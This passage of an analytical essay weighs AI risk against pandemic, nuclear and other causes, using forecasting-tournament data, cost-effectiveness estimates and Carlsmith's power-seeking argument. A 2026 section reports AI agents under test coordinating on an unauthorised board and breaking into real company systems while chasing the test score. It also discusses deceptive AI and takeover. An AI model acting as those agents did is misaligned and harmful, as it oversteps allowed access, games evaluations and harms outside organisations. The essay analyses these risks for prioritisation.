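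The remaining argument is that if people build a superintelligent AI that does what they want, it might detect every dangerous laboratory, design defences against new weapons and prevent anyone from building a hostile rival. *High risk, low reward* mentions this possibility in a footnote but does not discuss it further. This is a serious gap, because many longtermists who expect AGI soon also expect the danger to end this way. In the podcast interview *David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad why he would not discuss it. He answered that the longest written defence he could find was a comment of one or two paragraphs on an internet forum, and that he would only be answering speculation with more speculation.

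MacAskill's account of lock-in describes a government with AGI that could enforce a constitution for millions of years. Such a government could presumably enforce a ban on bioweapons too. But it might also be a bad government, and making it permanent would then be the catastrophe that other longtermists want to prevent. If many countries had AGI and none could control the others, technology would keep advancing and the danger might continue. AI is therefore the most plausible way for the time of perils to end quickly, but only some paths of AI development would end it.

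### How much doubt the calculation can absorb

A longtermist doesn't have to be sure that the danger will pass. If we give a 1% chance to the 200v case and a 99% chance to a constant 20% risk, the expected gain from a 10% cut is about 2.1v, roughly twenty times the gain under constant risk alone. The 200v case would contribute less than the constant-risk case only if its chance were below one in 2,000.

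*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point. It quotes the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who thought it would be overconfident to give a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. The reply adds that the risk might be constant and still low. The economist Nicholas Stern's widely used figure for extinction risk is 0.1% a year, but another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. Humanity's expected survival is about 1,000 years on Stern's figure and 10,000 on one ten times lower. If we find the two figures equally credible, it is 5,500 years, more than five times as long as on Stern's alone.

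In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad said he hears this kind of reply whenever he presents a paper. Someone accepts that his objection weakens the case for longtermism by a factor of a hundred million, but says the case is strong enough to survive. He thinks the reply works against one objection but not against all of them together. Longtermists often claim a lead of 10 to 15 "zeros", or factors of ten. Someone who gives up eight zeros over the size of the future population and nine over the time of perils has lost 17, which is more than that lead.

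He doubts the way longtermists estimate future population. They often multiply the number of people a region of space could support by how long it could support them. That method was reasonable when people had as many children as the land could feed. People in richer countries now have fewer children, about 1.6 per woman in the United States and fewer still in Japan and South Korea, so population depends much more on how many children parents want. This is a good objection to estimates of human numbers, but it applies much less to digital minds, which a company or government could copy without anyone choosing to become a parent.

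Adding up the zeros that each doubt removes from the estimate can also exaggerate how far the estimate should fall. Removing nine zeros because the danger may never pass means believing that the chance of its passing is only one in a billion, and it is hard to see what could justify so much confidence. The doubts also overlap if an AI powerful enough to end the danger would make digital minds easy to create. A world where the danger ends would then probably have digital minds too, so applying the full discount for each counts the same doubt twice.

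### Weak evidence and tiny probabilities

Thorstad's deeper worry is that nobody can forecast these things. He told Pierson and Gibert that any forecast mixes truth with random error and the biases of the forecaster's community, and that forecasts about distant centuries contain so little truth and so much error that they should hardly change our minds. People in effective altruism have also moved together from one view of the main danger to another, and he takes this as a sign that they are persuading each other without much new evidence.

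This is the correction that Smith and Winkler recommended for noisy estimates, applied to the whole future. It moves us back towards our prior beliefs, which here vary greatly from person to person. Thorstad says that after about an hour of discussion, he and an effective altruist usually agree that there is little evidence about whether existential risk will fall by several orders of magnitude. He then finds the idea that it will fall that far crazy, the other person finds it plausible, and neither has any more reasons to give. The lack of evidence therefore counts equally against confidence in the time of perils and confidence that risk will stay high forever.

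Thorstad prefers to answer arguments that have appeared in academic journals or at serious conferences. He has written about runaway improvement in AI and about whether AI systems would seek power, but he won't answer forum posts. The interviewers objected that philosophers ought to examine ideas that already direct billions of dollars. His rule may protect academic standards, but it also means that readers can infer little about an argument's quality from the lack of a published rebuttal.

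Another doubt concerns fanaticism, the willingness to give up any certain benefit for even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2021 that lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save far more lives in expectation than the best bednet charities could. Most people would hesitate to let children die of malaria for odds like that. Thorstad shares some of this discomfort but does not rest his case on it, because he knows of no otherwise appealing theory that avoids fanaticism.

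The objection is strongest when the catastrophe is very unlikely. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, Karnofsky writes that he is convinced of the importance of AI risk mostly because he thinks the risk is very large and very neglected, and that he would be less convinced if it were very small. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, which is far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. A single project may still have only a small chance of preventing the catastrophe, such as the 1 in 10,000 for the AI project in the example based on Ord's figures. But drivers wear seat belts even though the chance of a fatal crash on any one trip is much smaller than that.

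### What Rethink Priorities found

Rethink Priorities tested several of these doubts in its CURVE series (Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation). Clatterbuck's (2024) talk about the project, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes how her colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán modelled the value of the future by combining five assumptions about growth with several about risk. For example, risk might stay constant, fall after a time of perils, rise and fall in cycles, or decline steadily as people settle space. A future with a time of perils and cubic growth came out 110 million times as valuable as one with constant risk and no growth, so someone unsure which model is right should be very uncertain how much the future is worth.

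Another colleague, Laura Duffy, counted only the next three generations, or 120 to 180 years, and assumed that the population and the value of each life stayed about the same. According to Duffy, surveys of researchers in the field usually suggest that an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk per $1 billion. At under about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, existential risk work did roughly as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation. At much higher levels it did 10 to 50 times as much, and even under the most favourable assumptions, some of them very implausible, it did only about 100 times as much.

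Animal welfare did better than either. Under Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much chickens can feel, campaigns to free hens from cages were at least as good as existential risk work in every plausible scenario. Even with lower estimates for chickens, existential risk work was much better in only a couple of scenarios.

Clatterbuck stresses that projects can backfire. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 55% chance that any effect it has is good. If a good effect would remove 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion, the project removes 0.165 basis points on average, ignoring the chance of harm. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 132,000 lives at about $7,600 each. If the harmful effects would be as large as the good ones (Duffy assumed they would be smaller), the average falls to 0.03 basis points, and each life costs about $42,000.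 The chance of backfiring matters a good deal for AI, where longtermists disagree about which projects increase the danger.

CURVE also replaced expected value with decision rules that allow for risk aversion. Clatterbuck reports that the results sometimes favoured existential risk work more strongly and sometimes favoured global health and other causes. The result can depend on what a donor wants to avoid. Suppose one project will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving all 8 billion people. A donor who hates achieving nothing will choose the first, while one who mainly wants to avoid the worst possible outcome will choose the second, because extinction is worse than 1,000 deaths. A donor who fears doing harm may reject the second project if it could backfire. Risk aversion alone is therefore not a general reason to favour other causes over existential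 risk work.

### When the time of perils changes the order of the risks

Most of these doubts affect every existential risk equally. Whether the future is worth four centuries or 10,000, its value cancels out when we compare pandemics with AI. A donor who rejects the time of perils hypothesis may move money from existential risk to malaria, but has no reason yet to move it from AI to pandemics.

The value no longer cancels if well-built AI would end the danger. Suppose half of the worlds that survive this century will have AI that keeps later risk at 0.01%, while the other half will still face 20%. The safe worlds are worth about 10,000v and the others 5v, so the average surviving world is worth about 5,000v. A pandemic project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point therefore gains about 50v. An AI project with a one-in-a-hundred chance of replacing a hostile AI with a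 protective one gains about 100v, because every world it saves is a safe one.

With that advantage, the AI project would do about 1.2 times as much good as the pandemic project, reversing the example based on Ord's figures, in which the pandemic project did 1.67 times as much good as the AI project. AI work could be valuable even if it prevented no catastrophe. If 80% of worlds survive, raising the share of surviving worlds with protective AI from 50% to 51% gains about 80v, more than the pandemic project does.

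Only some work on AI would get this advantage. A permanent ban on AGI would do very badly on these assumptions, since nobody would ever build the AI that makes later centuries safe. A few years' delay that led to better-built AI could do well. If something else would end the danger, such as an international agreement or near-perfect defences against disease, work on that would get the advantage instead.

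### Whether present people's interests are enough

If AI is likely to kill everyone within a few decades, perhaps people can prioritize AI risk without a theory about the distant future. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He cited Cotra's estimate of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and pointed out that unaligned AI could kill most readers under 50 and everyone they know. He thought that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the next hundred years would rarely disagree in practice.

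Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made a similar claim in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He argued that the movement's main practical conclusions follow if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in our lifetimes and biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance.

The forecaster Eli Lifland tested this by counting only the lives of people alive now. These are the figures from *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), with the inputs behind them:

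| Work | Main inputs | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $100 million to $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $100 million a year for 30 years removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | About ten times as cost-effective as global health | $450 (equivalent) |
| Biological risk | $250 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk, with the resulting cost then divided by about 100 | $1,000 |
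| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of a war that kills 5 billion | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |

The AI figure of $375 per life assumes that $3 billion would remove 1% of a 10% risk. That lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which saves an expected 8 million of the 8 billion people alive. Lifland considered all these estimates so rough that differences of up to a hundredfold meant little. He concluded that existential risk work was about as cost-effective as the alternatives, and that strongly favouring it might require caring about future people.

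Several rows are less reliable than they look. The general figure comes from what a proposed fund hoped to achieve, so it doesn't show that projects that good exist. Lifland lowered the biological figure from about $104,000 per life to an optimistic $1,000 because his source called its estimate conservative and the work would also prevent smaller pandemics. He then said he was assuming that nuclear risk was as tractable as biological risk, but used $25 billion for each 1% removed instead of the source's $250 billion. The source's figure would give $12,500 per life, worse than bednets, while the hundredfold reduction he applied in the biological row would bring that down to $125, better than AI. The nuclear row also combines the chance of any nuclear war with the average death toll of a full-scale one, which makes the work look cheaper than it is.

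Nanda's thresholds leave out how much of the risk extra money can remove. By Lifland's method, if the risk from AI is 1% instead of 10%, and the same money still removes a hundredth of it, saving a life costs $3,750, barely less than through global health. At a biological risk of 0.1%, it costs about $30,000, several times more than through global health. The thresholds are enough only if extra money removes a larger share of the risk than Lifland assumed.

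In a smaller calculation, Alexander estimated that a one in a million chance of preventing the apocalypse saves about 7,000 lives on average, and that saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost around $30 million. He thought $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk. Lifland answered that this was far from obvious, because Alexander's break-even rate equals $3 billion for 0.01 percentage points, only three times as much as the proposed fund's least demanding target. But Lifland's own estimate for AI supports Alexander, since it implies that $30 million buys ten times the reduction needed to break even. They disagree mainly about how far to trust such estimates.

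One commenter on Lifland's post accepted that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but expected returns to be 10 to 100 times lower once the field had spent tens of billions. On Lifland's figure for AI, that would raise the cost of saving a life to between $3,750 and $37,500. Another commenter pointed out that the figures assume all of today's 8 billion people would still be alive when the catastrophe happened. If it could happen at any time this century, and the number of today's people still living fell steadily to zero by the century's end, it would kill only half of them on average, and the cost per life would double. Those who died would also be older and lose fewer years. This objection matters less for AI if the danger arrives within twenty years.

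The correction also depends on which people count morally. According to *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, some views give no weight to merely possible people but still count everyone who will exist whatever we do. On those views, setting a bomb to go off in 1,000 years is wrong because of the people it will kill, even though none of them is alive today. The same views would count all the victims of a catastrophe in 2090, but not the later generations who would never exist because of it.

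Alexander replied to Lifland that animal welfare was the only present-day cause that came close to existential risk as a priority, and that few people would choose bigger cages for chickens over saving everyone they love. That describes most people's priorities well, but it doesn't help a donor who wants to be impartial. Alexander also noted that an AI that destroyed all life would end animal suffering as well as animal pleasure. Counting chickens' welfare makes campaigns against cages more valuable, but it may also make human extinction seem less bad, or even good, to someone who thinks farm animals' lives contain far more suffering than happiness.

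A government can spend more on preventing AI catastrophe without resolving these doubts. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that such spending would pass the US government's ordinary cost-benefit tests, which value American lives at far more than $4,500 each. An impartial donor must meet a higher standard, because the money could go to bednets or to helping hens instead.

### Where the two views come apart

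Caring only about present people also changes how the risks rank. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all later generations. Someone who ignores those generations should care almost as much about a nuclear war that leaves 80 million survivors as about extinction, because the two do nearly the same harm to people alive now. They would also have less reason to pay for refuges from which a few thousand people could rebuild.

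MacAskill warned in a comment on Alexander's post that agreement between longtermists and people concerned with the present could easily break down as more money arrived or the evidence changed. He gave the example of someone who hears that AI will transform the world, decides the danger is small compared with the chance of living forever in bliss, and campaigns to build it faster.

Suppose well-built AGI would end ageing and disease. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive, so someone who counted only present people should accept delaying AGI by a year only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A longtermist who expected the future to last a million years would lose only a millionth of it by waiting, and should accept the delay if it cut the risk by more than 0.0001 percentage points.

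## How likely an AI catastrophe is beside other catastrophes

A donor choosing between AI and pandemics needs to know how much more likely one catastrophe is than the other. Comparing probabilities from different sources gives a poor answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070, while Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3% over a century. These estimates cover different periods, about fifty years and a hundred, and come from different people, one of whom may expect disaster more readily. Forecasters who give high figures for AI tend to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war too, so some of this pessimism cancels out when the same people estimate every risk with the same definition and deadline.

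Few sets of estimates meet that standard. In Ord's 2020 estimates, an AI catastrophe is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic, and in Cotra's it is about ten times as likely as a biological one. Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and biological causes about 2%. The largest comparison since then is a 2022 forecasting tournament.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

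The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and released the results in July 2023. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and general existential risk. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, debated them in mixed teams, and finally saw what other teams had written. Participants could revise their forecasts after each stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

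Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. For questions about later dates, it rewarded participants for predicting the answers of other superforecasters and experts. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of the danger, but knowing what others think is at most an indirect sign of being right. The superforecasters did better than the experts mainly because they could predict one another, perhaps because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

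The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* The last column is the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast.

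| Source of risk | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biology experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |

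The superforecasters, who were much less worried about AI than the experts were, still thought extinction from AI 38 times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. The experts thought it three times as likely. Their ratio is the same as Ord's, so the pandemic project in the earlier worked example still does 1.67 times as much good as the AI project. With the superforecasters' ratio, the AI project does 7.6 times as much good as the pandemic project. A donor who agrees with the superforecasters therefore has less reason to prefer either project to malaria nets, but more reason to prefer the AI project to the pandemic one.

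The ratio of 38 is fragile. The institute's funders worried about infohazards, so it left the pathogen questions out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys, without written arguments. Among superforecasters who answered the survey after the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.225%, which lowers the ratio to about 22. Before the tournament, the superforecasters had rated extinction from engineered pathogens about ten times more likely than they did afterward. Using that earlier figure with the main tournament's 0.38% for AI would give a ratio close to four.

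The experts' ratio has a different weakness, since it compares estimates from 29 AI experts with estimates from only seven biology experts. The ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap, since Williams reports that both the superforecasters and the experts as a whole thought AI more likely than biological causes to end humanity.

The wording of the questions may also have affected these tiny probabilities. In a public survey run alongside the tournament, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. When a reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* asked whether the experts' estimates for AI had the same problem, an employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for people who had already considered the subject or were used to probabilities.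 Nobody had tested this on such people.

Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median forecasts may therefore partly reflect the existing views of the effective altruism movement, whose priorities they are supposed to inform.

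Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only once, after the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion in an imagined world where no one was spending anything on these risks.

### Why a catastrophe may leave survivors

To meet the tournament's threshold for extinction, fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of 8 billion people. One that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war's blasts and probably the nuclear winter, and that even the worst pandemic might miss some islands and isolated Amazonian tribes. A hostile AI could hunt for survivors, which may be why the superforecasters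 thought an AI catastrophe was so much more likely than the others to end in extinction.

The tournament's forecasters made similar points about nuclear war. Most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a small Pacific island. The forecasters disagreed most about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Nobody has been able to test the models, which rely partly on comparisons with volcanic eruptions, and some forecasters suspected that researchers who campaign for arms control had exaggerated the danger. The nuclear experts thought catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction more than seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research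 Institute suggests, based on this difference, that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

The experts and superforecasters disagree more about engineered pathogens as the size of the disaster grows. The experts' estimate was about 2.6 times the superforecasters' for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of people, almost four times for one that kills more than 10%, and 100 times for extinction. Many forecasters saw little military use for a weapon that can't be aimed, especially when bullets and bombs are easier to use. That reasoning doesn't apply to a group that wants to kill everyone, a case some forecasters mentioned, though such a group would still have to reach people on remote islands.

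There would also have to be enough survivors to keep reproducing over the long run without dying out through inbreeding, epidemics or failed harvests. The smallest such number is called the minimum viable population. Campos assumed that about 1,000 people might be enough for humanity to recover, and the tournament counted anything under 5,000 as extinction. Survivors' prospects would also depend on whether they could reach one another, and 5,000 people in one fertile valley would have much better prospects than fifty isolated groups of 100. Even a population large enough to last might not rebuild an industrial civilisation.

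Arepo's method of counting permanent collapses as existential risk also works for the tournament's figures:

> existential risk ≈ extinction risk + chance of never recovering × (catastrophe risk − extinction risk)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity never recovers from a catastrophe that leaves survivors. The superforecasters' estimate of existential risk then rises from 0.074% to about 0.47% for nuclear war, and from 0.01% to about 0.09% for engineered pathogens. For AI it rises only from 0.38% to 0.56%, because a larger share of AI's catastrophe risk was already extinction risk. The risk from AI falls from 38 times the risk from pathogens to about six times, and from five times the risk from nuclear war to 1.2 times. If the chance of never recovering were above 14%, nuclear war would be the larger existential risk. On the experts' figures, with the same 10% chance, the risk from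 AI is still about three times the risk from either.

A 10% chance of never recovering is probably too high for most of these disasters, since a catastrophe in the tournament's sense could leave more than 7 billion people alive. If the chance is 1%, the superforecasters' figures again imply that AI is more than 20 times as likely as pathogens and 3.5 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. But the chance may be higher for AI than for other risks, because people who survived an AI takeover might live comfortably and never regain control. If half of the AI catastrophes that left survivors were permanent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1.3% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The tournament's figures may understate the existential risk from AI, because a takeover that killed hardly anyone would not count as a catastrophe.

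### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they reflect views from an early stage of the current progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had since resolved. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

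The experts had a better record on AI than the superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The experts did worse on hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in their own fields, which turned out to be right for AI. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, and their accuracy was not clearly related to how dangerous they thought the century would be.

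The superforecasters and the experts would still disagree about the risk from AI even if they agreed on when AGI will arrive. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters raised their median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' figure is still about a sixth of the experts', and the remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do. If the superforecasters' estimate for pathogens stayed at 0.01%, their estimate for AI would grow to 100 times that figure, although AGI might also make pathogens more dangerous.

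Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, complained that he had met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype. His account, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, is a reason to give the AI forecasts less weight. But when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most did not want to change their answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views.

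The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, but neither shows how the risk from AI compares with other risks.

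The institute also worked with the Open Nuclear Network to ask more than 150 nuclear experts and superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe was to kill over 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance to a nuclear disaster killing more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. Superforecasters therefore gave the much smaller disaster a lower probability. The five extra years and the change of participants may explain some of this, but it suggests that a twofold difference between risks means very little if the estimates come from separate studies.

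### The argument that AI would seek power

People who expect an AI takeover usually have a specific mechanism in mind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Carlsmith's version of the argument, in which six claims hold by 2070:

1. People can build AI systems that are powerful and able to pursue goals, at a price they can afford.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
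3. Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the first claim a probability of 65%. He gave the second 80%, the third 40%, and the fourth 65%, in each case assuming the earlier claims are true. Multiplying these gives about 14%. His total of 5% implies that he gave the last two claims together a probability of about 37% if the first four are true.

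The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system could likewise have several goals that restrain one another. Most people who want more power don't want to rule the world.

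Thorstad concludes that defenders need a much stronger claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". Under this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. He argues that nobody has established this, and that the third and fourth claims therefore lack enough support. He does not try to prove that AI systems won't seek power.

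Those who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe often start with examples of training that went wrong. Developers rewarded one system for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was meant to open chests but learned to collect keys instead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that tries to cure cancer quickly by giving everyone tumours and testing drugs on them. Thorstad replies that the real examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that a capable system would understand what its instructions meant. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

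Other researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In 2021, the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in a certain model, keeping its options open helps an agent achieve most goals it might have. Thorstad argues that such theorems do not prove the stronger claim either. For instance, an agent could keep its options open by avoiding shutdown and still leave people in charge of everything else.

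The GPT-4o example is weak evidence, because an AI system can give the right answer and still act differently. Researchers who worry about deception argue that a system planning a takeover would have good reason to sound harmless, as Thorstad acknowledges. A polite refusal in a short conversation is also little evidence of how a system would behave over days of work with access to money and computers.

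Defenders can also answer that Thorstad asks for more than the argument needs. Carlsmith's fourth claim is only that *some* misaligned systems seek power, and some participants in the 2022 tournament noted that AI might only have to succeed once. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of attempting a takeover, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63%. But similarly built systems would not be independent, and an attempt would have to overcome people and probably other AI systems. The reply therefore strengthens the fourth claim more than the fifth.

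Someone persuaded by Thorstad might lower the fourth claim's probability from 65% to 6.5%, which would cut Carlsmith's total from 5% to 0.5% and put the pandemic project far ahead in the worked example. The criticism doesn't similarly lower estimates of the risk of extreme power concentration, because a dictator could use obedient AI to seize a country without any misalignment. A longtermist could therefore accept all of Thorstad's paper and still put AI first.

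### What the two sides disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast to find out whether people differ over AI because they care about different things or because they expect different things to happen. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and then to find where two guests contradicted each other.

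On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. The two conclusions contradicted each other in about 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes and seldom about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects defences to keep pace with attacks, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would require software that never has a serious bug, and that people would get no second chance after a failure.

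Podcast guests are not a representative sample of AI researchers or longtermists, and they may not give their real reasons in an interview. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, so the language models had to infer it. Human coders checked the reasoning for a sample of 30 speakers. Still, the finding is consistent with the tournament's results, where assuming that AGI would arrive closed only part of the gap between the groups. If the two sides disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence could in principle settle the disagreement, though some of that evidence may not be available until AGI exists.

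### The incidents and the laboratory trial of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Later that month, the news agency Anadolu reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

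These incidents support part of the power-seeking argument. Thorstad could dismiss the tomato and key examples because they involved simple systems, but the agents in July were capable language models, and they still harmed an outside company while pursuing a goal as narrow as a test score. The attack also shows that many agents can work together without permission. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use because the test was about hacking. The agents also did not try to gain lasting control over people, which the fifth claim requires, and a company could discover and stop the break-in.

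The incidents should change someone's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover more if they would be surprising in a world where AI never takes over. Suppose a donor starts with a 10% chance of takeover and thinks incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now in a world heading that way. If they had a 60% chance of happening without a takeover, because tests often go wrong, the donor's estimate should rise to about 14%. If that chance was only 20%, the estimate should rise to 33%. Someone who expected such accidents either way can therefore reasonably change their estimate very little.

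The best experimental evidence about novices and biology points the other way, though not strongly. In February 2026, researchers reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, which is evidence against the idea that those models had already made difficult laboratory work easy for anyone. But a trial of this size can miss a substantial effect on a task that few people complete. If half the participants had AI help and 5% of people would have succeeded without it, doubling that rate would have meant about four extra successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

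The trial also tested only one step towards a catastrophe. It did not study trained virologists or government weapons programmes, and newer models may help more than those tested. Making a pathogen that could kill everyone, and spreading it to people on islands and in bunkers, would be far harder than the work these novices attempted. Most of the uncertainty about extinction lies in those later steps, so even a clearly positive result would not have given a probability of extinction.

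If AI doubled the extinction risk from engineered pathogens while the risk from AI itself stayed the same, the pandemic project in the worked example would do 3.3 times as much good as the AI project on the experts' figures, up from 1.67 times. On the superforecasters' figures, the AI project would still do almost four times as much good as the pandemic project.

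## What an extra dollar or worker achieves in each field

Even if AI is three times as likely as a pandemic to end humanity, the next dollar may do more good in pandemic work, because the best AI projects may already have funding. The best use of that dollar depends on how quickly the value of extra funding falls as each field grows.

### How to divide a budget between causes

Returns are linear if every dollar does as much good as the one before it. If returns are linear in both fields and a dollar spent on AI removes even 1% more risk than one spent on pandemics, moving a dollar from pandemics to AI always helps. The whole budget should then go to AI.

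Returns are logarithmic if each doubling of a field's resources does the same amount of good. Growing from $10 million to $20 million then does as much good as growing from $100 million to $200 million, so a dollar does a tenth as much good in the larger field. The earlier formula of importance, tractability and neglectedness implies logarithmic returns if tractability stays constant as a field grows.

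Let S be the size of a problem, T its tractability and x the resources it receives. With logarithmic returns, the total good done rises in line with S × T × ln(x), so the next dollar does good in proportion to S × T ÷ x. Now divide a budget M between two causes. If a dollar did more good in one than in the other, moving it there would help, so under the best split it must do equal good in both:

> S₁T₁ ÷ x₁ = S₂T₂ ÷ x₂

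The two amounts are therefore in the same ratio as S₁T₁ and S₂T₂. Since they add up to M:

> x₁ = M × S₁T₁ ÷ (S₁T₁ + S₂T₂)

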